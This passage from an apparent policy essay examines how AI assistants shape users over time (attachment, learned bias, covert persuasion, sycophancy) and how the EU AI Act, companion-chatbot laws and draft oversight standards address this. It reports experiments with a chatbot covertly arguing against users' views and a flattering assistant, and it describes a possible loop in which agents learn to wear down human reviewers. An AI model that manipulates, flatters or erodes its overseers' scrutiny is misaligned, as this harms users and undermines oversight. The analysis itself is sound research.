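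Kirk and colleagues interpret this with a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. About 23% of participants showed a similar pattern, becoming sadder at parting from the chatbot while enjoying it less. The pattern also appeared among users of relationship-avoiding chatbots, so the 23% can't all be attributed to relationship-seeking ones. The chatbot's manner had a much smaller effect, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also personal, the figure was one in 11.

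The warm versions briefly improved participants' mood after a conversation, but after a month they had no detectable effect on emotional health or loneliness. Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The researchers suspect this difference reflects a missed benefit rather than direct harm.

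The trial is well designed, and it shows that a chatbot's manner can change how attached people become within a month. It also shows that growing attachment isn't evidence that the chatbot is doing them good. It doesn't show that a fifth of users become addicted. The increase in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and being sad to say goodbye is normal. Another 45% came to like the chatbot more and want it more, as people do with a good hobby.

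People may also carry an attachment from one product to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues gave 110 users of AI companions a generic chatbot to talk to once a week. By the third week, the users' view of the chatbot had begun to resemble their view of their own companions. If that is typical, a rule that only makes it easier to switch providers will do little to help someone who is already dependent.

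### A year later

Suh and colleagues followed people for much longer. They surveyed 114 Americans who had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024, in which some used AI as they normally would and others had to discuss social and emotional matters with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day. A year later, they found no reliable difference between the two groups in problematic use, dependence or loneliness, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest lasting effect.

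Problematic use was low overall, averaging 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. People who reported stronger motives for using AI in 2024, whether to escape their problems, find company, be entertained or get things done, tended to report more problematic use in 2025. This link was explained mainly by their use of AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties, and much less by how often they used it. A daily time limit would therefore probably miss many of the people who need help, and it would annoy many others.

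Some of that link may come from the questions themselves, because the scale for problematic use also includes turning to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Suh and colleagues also measured problematic use only once, so they can't show that it grew. The 35 people who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition than those who stayed, so the reassuring average may leave out the most vulnerable users.

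Their results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues. Most people can talk to a chatbot for a month and then leave it, while a few develop a habit they struggle to control. A provider with 100 million users could still have a great many users with such a habit.

### Learning a machine's bias

An AI system can influence people who feel no affection for it and never even converse with it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people to look at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judge whether each group was on the whole more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time. Because the human answers were inconsistent, the program could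 predict them better by amplifying their slight lean towards "sad".

New participants then judged faces, saw the program's answer, and could change their own. They had no overall bias before using the program. By the last round they had learned its bias, and 61% of their first answers, given before they saw the program's answer for that face, were "sad". People who saw other people's answers instead of the program's did not become more biased.

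Hiding each of the assistant's scores until the recruiter has entered her own stops her from copying it, but after comparing several hundred of her scores with the assistant's, she may have learned to score as it does.

The same process can improve people's judgement. In another experiment, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. An accurate program made their own estimates more accurate, while a biased one made them more biased. The two programs influenced people equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more and underestimated the influence of the biased one.

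Judging flashing faces and moving dots is unlike most everyday decisions. Participants had no strong opinions about them, received a long series of consistent signals, and had no other way to find out the right answer. A recruiter, by contrast, gets at least some independent feedback when she hears how her new colleagues are getting on. But Glickman and Sharot also found the effect with a more realistic task. People saw pictures of financial managers from a popular image generator, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, they were more likely to choose a white man when asked who was probably a financial manager.

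### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people were randomly assigned to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

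Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Some of the larger effect would presumably fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained after a month. At that rate, about 8 of the 21 points would remain, still far more than the effect of the covert argument.

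Other research helps explain the difference. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in almost 19,000 conversations. The AI was more persuasive, mainly because it could quickly supply a lot of information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A chatbot that makes an occasional remark in a conversation about household bills lacks the advantage of supplying a lot of information quickly. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when told to argue for a side, but that their ordinary political leanings had no detectable effect.

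These results considerably weaken the fear that a company could quietly reverse its users' political opinions. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the persuasive power seen in studies hasn't appeared in the real world at all. That is some evidence against large effects, although small ones would be hard to see. A shift of 1 point is tiny for an individual's agency, but it could still decide a close election if one company moved all its users in the same direction.

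Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their argument is convincing for politics but less so for personal advice, since people ask for it. The consultant, for example, started the conversation about her brother and wanted the assistant's opinion.

The covert chatbot also argued against what people already believed, whereas a sycophantic one pushes them the way they already lean. People notice and resist an unwelcome argument more readily than a welcome one. We can also learn little from the experiment about influence that works through which options people are shown. The man whose taste drifted from historical novels to thrillers never heard an argument against historical novels, which just stopped appearing on his list.

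Slow, unnoticed influence from AI therefore seems weak when people already hold an opinion and the AI argues against it now and then, and stronger when they have no firm view and receive the same signal hundreds of times. Nobody has yet run an eight-week trial of flattery, which would test the consultant's case much better than either kind of experiment does.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

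Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices. It has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, so it protects private users whom the rules on human oversight leave out. Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns the exploitation of vulnerable people. Point (a) has several elements, and it would apply to a flattering assistant that nobody designed to harm anyone only if the assistant met all of them.

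The consultant's provider easily meets the first element of the ban, which covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it.

The prohibition also requires that the system deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Flattery isn't subliminal, since the consultant reads every word. The provider's lawyer would argue that it isn't purposeful either, because the assistant learned to flatter from users' ratings. But the European Commission accepts in its non-binding 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. This defence also gets weaker over time if the provider reads the research, measures the flattery in its own product and keeps it because it retains customers.

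The technique must then have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Because the effect is enough, the consultant doesn't have to prove at this stage what the company wanted. The experiments on sycophancy are relevant evidence, but a court might doubt that a one-point shift on a seven-point scale is an appreciable impairment.

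The distortion must also cause her to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken. A randomised trial can show that flattery makes people in a group apologise less often, but it can't show that this woman, who had only half intended to call her brother, would have called him without it.

Finally, the practice must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to, whether to her or to someone else. Her brother's hurt feelings probably don't count. A long estrangement might, particularly if it damaged someone's mental health. Recital 29 of the Act mentions harms that accumulate over time, which helps in cases of long use, but causation is even harder to prove in those cases because a family quarrel that lasts two years usually has several causes.

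Point (b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", whether or not they use a manipulative technique. The objective or effect must again be to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This could cover a companion chatbot that talks a fourteen-year-old out of seeing her friends. It doesn't protect the consultant, who is healthy, well paid and middle-aged. Loneliness could count as a social situation, but the recital's examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, which suggests a narrower meaning.

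The flattering assistant would therefore probably escape both bans. That may be right for a single piece of bad advice, because Article 5 carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A ban broad enough to cover every flattering reply would also cover many that are merely kind. Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy a "currently unregulated" harm and suggest that regulators could require providers to measure it before release. Such a test would not require proving what one person would have done, because it would examine the assistant's replies across thousands of cases.

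### Laws for companion chatbots

Some legislators have written rules for people's relationships with AI. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like interactive AI that address dependence more directly.

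| | New York | California | China (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally |
| Notice that it is AI | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours of continued use | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | For all users, with further reminders at signs of over-dependence |
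| Reminder to take a break | None | Every three hours by default, for known minors | After two hours of continuous use |
| Dependence | No specific duty | No specific duty | Providers must assess it and intervene, and may not make it a design goal |

The legal definitions matter because they determine whether the laws cover general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, a third of participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and general-purpose assistants were much more popular for this than companion apps. New York's definition covers only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A calendar assistant that only answers the consultant's questions would probably fall outside it. California's definition depends more on what a chatbot can do, so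 it could cover a general-purpose assistant, although it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

The American laws also rely heavily on telling people that they are talking to a machine. This prevents a real deception, but it doesn't seem to reduce influence much. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some were told that an AI had written them, some that a human expert had, and others were told nothing. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it, but support for the policies rose by nearly 10 points on average whatever the label said.

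Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted personal advice about a quarrel less when they thought it came from an AI, but sycophantic advice affected their view of the quarrel just as much. The consultant already knows that her assistant is software, and reminding her every three hours doesn't help her judge whether it would have disagreed with her.

A warning about what the system does may work better than a label saying what it is. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief intervention gave people some protection. For sycophancy, an equivalent might be a notice that the assistant tends to take the user's side, with a button that asks it to argue the other person's case. But people quickly get used to warnings, so they might stop pressing the button after the first month.

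Break reminders respond to the length of a session, but the study by Suh and colleagues suggests that the purpose of use matters more than its amount. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became attached to a chatbot by talking to it for five to ten minutes a day, so they would never have seen a reminder that appears after two or three hours. Such reminders may still help a teenager who talks to a companion all night.

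The Chinese draft avoids some of these problems because it requires providers to look for signs of dependence in users. Of the rules compared here, it comes closest to following what happens to a person over time. Its ban on making dependence a design goal has the same weakness as the word "purposefully" in Article 5, since a company can aim only to satisfy its customers and still make them dependent. The duty to assess users avoids that weakness, but it requires providers to analyse users' emotions and some of their most private conversations. A provider would then have a list of the people who find it hardest to leave, and if it earns money when they stay, it could use the list to keep them.

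## How fixed legal requirements deal with change

What a law requires can change with circumstances even if its wording stays the same. A rule that drivers must keep a safe distance, for example, requires a larger gap in rain than in sunshine. The AI Act's fixed duties can also accommodate change. The Act has rules for systems that learn, for updates, for companies that alter someone else's product, and for risks that appear only after release. But these rules handle some changes in the recruiter's work better than others.

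### When a change requires a new assessment

The Act's definition of an AI system mentions adaptiveness after deployment, so learning after deployment doesn't take a system outside the rules. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) interpret this phrase broadly to cover learning within a conversation, accumulated memory and adjustments based on feedback. On their reading, the notes that the recruiter's assistant stores about her count as adaptiveness.

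The AI Act measures change against the system's intended purpose. The provider sets out that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. The provider therefore writes its own baseline. A provider that sells a hiring assistant as support for recruiters who read every application sets a narrower baseline than one that promises only faster shortlists.

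Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change after release also counts if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. In both cases, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, even if only an existing customer will use the modified system.

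Article 43(4) also exempts some planned changes. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider settled in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. For example, the provider could plan to retrain the assistant every month on recruiters' decisions and release the new version only if it passes a fixed set of tests. Without the exemption, the provider might need twelve conformity assessments a year.

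The Act doesn't define how specific a plan must be, though a plan to "improve the model from time to time" surely isn't specific enough. In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

The provider of a recruitment system carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. So the company that wants to release an update decides whether it had planned the update and whether the update affects compliance. An authority can demand the documents later, but it needs a reason to do so.

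The Act does have one check that depends only on time. When an outside body certifies an Annex III system, the certificate lasts at most four years, and the provider can renew it only after a reassessment, even if nothing has changed. This can apply to biometric systems, but not to the recruiter's assistant, which never gets such a certificate.

A competing assistant that came to market in November 2027, just before the high-risk rules start, would be exempt until its design changed significantly. Legal 500 explains that authorities would judge the exemption by type and model, so a copy of the same model sold in 2029 would presumably be exempt too. The provider would have a good reason to avoid any change that might count as significant, even a helpful one.

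### Duties that continue after release

Other duties apply whether or not a change is substantial. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks in a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life, with regular reviews. The provider must also evaluate new risks that show up in data on actual use. However, Article 9(3) limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. These include a page layout that hides the rejected CVs, but probably not a decision by the head of HR to double the recruiter's vacancies.

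The data come from post-market monitoring under Article 72. The provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse information on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and evaluate whether the system still complies. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, non-binding guidance that includes a template replaces it. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for recruitment systems.

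Article 72 requires monitoring to include, where relevant, the system's interaction with other AI systems, but it has no similar phrase about interaction with people. The Act also defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a provider could argue that it only has to monitor how well the assistant ranks applicants, not what the recruiter does with the ranking.

If the provider has reason to think the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately.

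For systems that continue to learn, Article 15(4) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose 100 applicants with steady careers and 100 who have changed careers are equally good. The assistant shortlists 30 from the first group and 20 from the second, and the recruiter invites half of each, so 15 and 10 get interviews. If the provider retrains the assistant on all 200 applications, the data will include interviews for 15% of the people with steady careers and 10% of the career changers. The assistant will then learn to prefer steady careers, although the recruiter treated everyone she saw equally.

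The provider can correct for this by comparing only the applicants she looked at, since she invited 50% in both groups. The correction works only as long as she forms her own opinion of them. If she starts inviting people in the order of their scores, her decisions will just repeat the assistant's rankings. Article 15(4) may therefore give the provider a reason to care whether she still judges applicants for herself, but only because the assistant is trained on her decisions.

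All of this requires records. The system must be able to log events relevant to monitoring it. For remote biometric identification, the log must include who checked each match. No equivalent rule covers recruitment, so a provider might log every override but not whether the recruiter opened an application. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. By June 2029, an employer that kept them for only six months would have no record of how the recruiter worked in her first weeks, when she read every CV.

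### Four changes in the recruiter's work

Suppose the provider switches to a newer model in October 2028, and the recruiter's shortlist shrinks from ten names to five. The assistant's purpose has not changed, so whether the switch is a substantial modification depends first on whether the provider had planned it. It is not one if the provider's initial assessment described the switch and the tests a new model would have to pass. The instructions for use must also list such planned changes, so the recruiter's employer could have warned her.

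If the provider hadn't planned the switch, it has to decide whether the new model affects compliance. The accuracy stated in the instructions may no longer be correct, or the reasons for each score may be harder to interpret. A model could also be more accurate on average but worse for applicants with foreign degrees. The definition leaves open whether a pure improvement "affects" compliance, and a provider in a hurry will probably assume that it doesn't. Still, the Act works best in cases like this, where an engineer made a definite change on a known date.

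Memory is harder to classify because nobody makes a single decision to change the system. By June 2029 the assistant has stored hundreds of notes on the recruiter's remarks, including one from early 2028 about consultants who left within a year. The provider designed the memory function and presumably covered it in the initial assessment, so the provider can argue that every later note was foreseen. But the provider could plan only how the assistant stores notes, not what they contain. It may have tested the assistant with an empty memory, while the recruiter's assistant holds eighteen months of her opinions.

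Article 15 would still apply, because it requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life, and an assistant that gradually marks down former consultants arguably doesn't. The rule on feedback loops applies only if stored notes count as learning, which is less certain. The notes are ordinary text, so someone could read them and delete the one about consultants. Finding and removing a preference that further training has spread across a model's parameters is much harder. Monitoring would be difficult in practice, because a provider with 2,000 customers has, in effect, 2,000 different assistants.

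In the spring of 2029 the employer introduces a workflow in which the assistant sends all rejections at six o'clock unless the recruiter objects. If the provider offers this as a setting and its instructions allow it, the employer hasn't modified the system, although the recruiter has far less influence over what happens when she does nothing. If the instructions require a person to confirm each rejection, the employer breaks Article 26(1), which obliges deployers to follow the provider's instructions.

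The employer might also start using the scores to decide which of its own staff to promote. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a system's provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The employer's case may fit neither rule. The assistant was already high-risk, and the employer hasn't altered the software, so it isn't clear that the new use counts as "a change to an AI system".

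An employer that repurposes an ordinary chatbot to screen applicants could therefore become a provider, while one that extends a recruitment tool to promotions might only be breaking the instructions. A court could avoid this odd result by treating a new purpose as a change to the system. Article 25 gives that reading some support because it implies that someone other than the provider can modify a system's purpose.

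Finally, suppose the assistant, its memory and the workflow all stay the same, but the recruiter stops reading the files. Nobody has changed the AI system, so there is no substantial modification, no new conformity assessment is due, and nobody becomes a provider. Her employer must still assign oversight to a competent person and give that person enough support, but the Act sets no date for checking this again. The employer must also monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if the instructions don't mention how many files she should read, the employer could conclude that nothing is wrong.

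If the recruiter worked for a city council, Article 27 would address the change more directly. It requires public bodies and some private companies, such as those providing public services, to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how they carry out human oversight, and if the council later considers the description out of date, it must update it. A council that had written "a recruiter reads every application" would have to correct that sentence once it realised she didn't. But the article doesn't require the council to check whether the description is still accurate, and it doesn't apply to an ordinary private employer.

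| Change | New conformity assessment? | Other rules that could apply | Who would have to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance | Accuracy, instructions, monitoring | Provider |
| Accumulated memory | Probably not, if the provider planned the function | Consistent performance, perhaps feedback loops | Provider, customer by customer |
| New workflow | Only if it amounts to a change in the system | Following the instructions, perhaps becoming a provider | Employer |
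| Recruiter stops reading | No | Competence and support; impact assessment for public bodies | Employer |

If the recruiter's inattention led to discrimination, the provider might also have to report it. A malfunction that leads to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights is a "serious incident", which the provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of it. But by then the applicants have already lost the job, and someone other than the recruiter must have noticed the problem.

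### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a more developed system for planned changes. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit power to approve "predetermined change control plans", and two years later the FDA finalised guidance on such plans for AI devices. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

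A plan has three parts. The first describes the modifications, including whether the manufacturer will make them automatically or by hand, and whether they will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and update procedures. In the third, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, individually and in combination.

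For example, the manufacturer of software that marks suspected polyps during a colonoscopy might plan to retrain it once a year on new recordings. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 95% of the polyps in a test set never used for training, without raising more false alarms than the old version. If the new version found only 94%, hospitals would keep the old one. If the manufacturer also wanted the software to diagnose cancer, the company would need to make a new submission, because that is a different use.

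The American approach resembles the exemption in Article 43(4), but the FDA examines the plan for changes before the device goes on sale, whereas the provider of a recruitment assistant approves its own plan. The American plan must also state the tests in advance, which makes it harder to call an update "planned" afterwards.

Clinicians appear in these plans mainly as people the manufacturer must tell about an update. A manufacturer may also have to test a new version with doctors, since many devices work only when a doctor uses them. The test would measure how well doctors use the new version at that time, but not whether they can still find polyps without it. A manufacturer could have followed a change control plan fully even if its software caused the decline at the four Polish centres, which is uncertain.

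This limit exists because the FDA regulates products and generally leaves the practice of medicine to doctors, hospitals and the states. Someone else may therefore be checking the doctors, but a plan for changing the device doesn't require that check.

### Whether AI agents fit the categories

The rules on change assume that one can say what the system is and who has changed it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents make this difficult. In their view, the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided between clearly defined roles. They think these assumptions may hold for conventional AI but not for agents that act and adapt on their own.

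A recruitment agent, for example, might use the employer's calendar and email, a background-check service and a second agent that conducts first interviews, so it is hard to say where the system ends. If an applicant is unfairly rejected, the fault may lie with the company that trained the model, the provider that built the agent, the background-check service or the employer that connected them. Each may know little about what the others have changed.

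Gardhouse and colleagues' main illustration, which concerns stability, is a small shop that Anthropic had its model Claude run in its office in 2025. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave generous discounts to employees who asked for them. It did much better in Anthropic's offices with newer models and a second agent as "CEO", but at The Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because changing the users was enough to change the result. A provider that tests an agent with its own staff may learn little about how the agent will behave at a customer's office.

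Nannini and colleagues accept that agents strain the Act's assumptions but think it already addresses the risks in principle. The legislators defined AI systems by what they do, so the Act can cover agents without mentioning them. An agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails is high-risk, as a simpler ranking program would be. The draft standard on risk management also requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is.

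Nannini and colleagues treat drift, a gradual change in an agent's behaviour while it is running, as the most difficult problem. They ask when expected adaptation becomes a substantial modification, and conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. On this view, the Act is strict enough that it would keep such agents off the market. They advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects.

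The two papers are compatible. A law can forbid untraceable drift and still fail to stop it, particularly when providers assess themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that regulators have the expertise and resources to intervene. The Digital Omnibus has since made the AI Office responsible for most systems built by the same company as the underlying model. A national authority that suspects a breach by such a provider can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will, and an agent could receive several updates in that time.

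The three assumptions Gardhouse and colleagues criticise are about products and the companies behind them. The Act also seems to assume that the people overseeing a system can still do in its second year what they could do in its first week. That assumption can fail even for a simple program with clear limits and a single provider.

### What "effectively overseen" can cover

A defender of the Act could reply that it doesn't need a separate rule for every kind of change. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively for as long as it is in use, and Article 72 requires the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. Suppose the provider's data show that 60% of recruiters open some rejected applications in their first month, but only 8% do so after a year. The provider then has reason to think that ordinary people can't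 oversee its product effectively for long, and Article 20 requires it to correct the problem.

This is a good argument and probably the best reading of the Act. If it is right, the Act's requirements can detect and correct the weakening of an overseer when the weakening is common, the provider has the data, and a better design would help. The claim that they do neither would then be too strong.

The provider's lawyer would point out that Article 14 requires only that people *can* oversee the system, and that the recruiters could open the files but have chosen not to. This argument is weaker if the design encourages recruiters to stop opening them, for example by putting rejected applications behind three extra clicks. It is stronger if most recruiters at other companies still read the files and only this recruiter has stopped. In that case, the provider's data might not show a problem, and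 only her employer could discover it.

Open-ended wording also makes it hard to know in advance what the law requires. A driver can judge a safe distance by looking at the road, but a provider can't easily tell whether 8% is too low. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily address. Until a court or regulator decides, cautious providers may do more than the law requires, and others will wait to see whether anyone complains.

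### The draft standard on human oversight

Technical standards are supposed to reduce this uncertainty. The European standards bodies first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in a draft called prEN 18229-1, and Spain's AI agency still referred to it under that title in December (AESIA, 2025). The standards bodies have since divided the draft, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the version of prEN 18229-1 that went out for comment in May, covers only logging.

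The draft standard prEN 18229-3 now covers human oversight. Germany's standards institute published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Because it is still a draft, following it doesn't yet give a provider any legal protection. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that only EN 18286, on quality management, gives that protection so far. EN 18286 is also relevant to change, because a quality management system must include procedures for handling modifications. But it covers how the provider organises its work and doesn't address whether a recruiter can catch a mistake.

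The contents list published by DIN shows that the new draft covers much more than a stop button. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover how quickly a person has to react, overload, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible. Two clauses deal with automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing, and a provider that has to test for the bias can't comply just by displaying a warning.

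Another clause, "Review of oversight assignments", could matter even more when a system is used for a long time. If the final version requires someone to check periodically whether the assigned person can still do the job, it would provide the repeated check that the Act lacks. A requirement only to keep a list of names up to date would make no difference to the recruiter. The draft also has a clause on the competence of reviewers, but it is in the part on remote biometric identification.

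BSI, the British standards body, says on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page that the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is therefore aimed more at the software company than at the recruiter's employer, but it could still affect the employer indirectly. VDE, a German engineering association, expected the standard to cover the competency requirements that providers include in their instructions for use. Deployers must follow those instructions, so if a provider wrote that overseers must pass a test every six months, the employer would have to arrange one. But a provider that wants to sell its product has little reason to add such a requirement unless the standard requires it.

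Much therefore depends on the committees that write these standards, and Gardhouse and colleagues fear that industry could use its place on them to weaken the rules. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the committees' work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards arrive late or do too little for fundamental rights. Otherwise, providers can use the oversight standard to show that they comply once the Commission has accepted it. If the clause on reviewing assignments requires only a check that somebody still holds the role, the recruiter will pass in June 2029 without having opened a rejected application since the previous autumn.

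## Proposals for rules that follow use over time

The draft standard leaves open whether anyone must check that the recruiter can still do her job in her second year. Four recent proposals would add to the AI Act on this point. One focuses on the agent's instructions, another on the design of the work, a third on the results that the person and system achieve together, and the fourth on the overseer herself. Aviation regulators also have some relevant practical experience, since they have tested overseers repeatedly for decades.

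### Deciding before the agent runs

An agent that handles dozens of messages an hour leaves nobody time to approve each one, and a monthly review may come too late to prevent harm. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, therefore want people to make more of the decisions before the agent starts. The person responsible for the agent writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For a recruitment agent, it might look like this:

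- **Purposes:** find an accountant who can start in May.
- **Limits on authority:** the agent may book interviews, but may not reject anyone with a certain accounting qualification.
- **Considerations:** the company wants to give career changers a fair chance. This guides the agent where no rule settles the matter.
- **Escalation triggers:** the agent hands a case back when it is uncertain, or when one week's rejections fall unusually heavily on one group.

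The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards the recruiter inspects what it did, revises the agenda and starts the next round. She can still step in while the agent is working, but she mostly does so when one of the triggers alerts her.

Inspection focuses on patterns because actions that are reasonable individually can add up to a result nobody wanted. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent answers her email. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to students who want supervision. She would have approved each refusal but is appalled by the overall pattern. A human secretary would probably have learned from working with her that students come first, but she has to tell the agent.

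The employer would write the agenda as part of its duties as deployer. The provider would have to build an agent that can follow the agenda, keeps records a person can read, and adopts revisions quickly. Baum and colleagues think this arrangement is compatible with Article 14. They leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification, which would turn the employer into a provider. If it could, employers would have a good reason to give their agents vague instructions.

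The proposal also addresses cases where the provider, employer and recruiter blame one another. Under it, whoever sets the agenda must answer for harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. She owes the rejected applicant an explanation, which may show that she isn't to blame. If the software failed to follow a sensible agenda, the provider owes an explanation too, and neither party's duty reduces the other's. Who has to pay compensation is a separate question.

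Baum and colleagues concede that a company could produce agendas and inspections that satisfy an auditor but change nothing. A more serious difficulty is that inspection requires judgement, which long use may have weakened. If the recruiter's idea of a strong applicant has shifted towards the assistant's rankings, she will write that idea into the agenda and find nothing to correct afterwards. Applicants don't share her habits, so letting them contest the results would help, but they would need a right to do so and enough information to use it.

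Baum and colleagues think that today's agents probably don't meet the proposal's technical requirements. If effective oversight depends on those requirements, they think companies should postpone high-risk uses until agents meet them.

### Changing the product and the workplace

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI wears down the overseer, and they propose changing the conditions in which she works. Some of their proposals are for developers, who could add friction at chosen points. The software could make the recruiter record her own view before it shows a score, or let her decide whether to see the score at all. Before an important approval, it could ask her what evidence would change her mind. It could also present each completed unit of work as a batch, so that she sees a week's rejections side by side.

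The employer would be responsible for breaks, shifts and regular work without AI. It would also drop targets that reward speed over care and make sure that the overseer doesn't gain from approving the output, as a recruiter would if their bonus depended on filling vacancies quickly.

Mitchell and colleagues would also measure oversight while it happens. Warning signs include review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and a reviewer who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. The employer could test oversight more directly by planting known errors, called "canaries", in the agent's output. If the recruiter misses one, the employer could give her a break, other work or retraining.

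Developers have their own reason to care about tired reviewers. If people approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries and the developer trains the agent on those approvals, the agent may produce more such summaries, which make the next reviewer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk, not as something they have observed.

Breaks, rotation and planted errors have an advantage over anticipatory oversight because they don't depend on the overseer noticing her own decline. But Mitchell and colleagues assembled their list from research on many kinds of automation and added a few ideas of their own. Nobody has tested the full list on people who supervise an agent for a year, so legislators can't yet know which parts are worth requiring.

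Competition may not lead providers to discourage over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like a system less when it discourages them from relying on it too much. A provider that does this could lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a reason to impose the same duty on both once effective measures are known.

### A track record for the pair

A regulator could leave the design to companies and look only at results. One tempting standard is complementarity, which a person and an AI system achieve if they make fewer errors together than either makes alone. With *L* for the error rate, the condition is:

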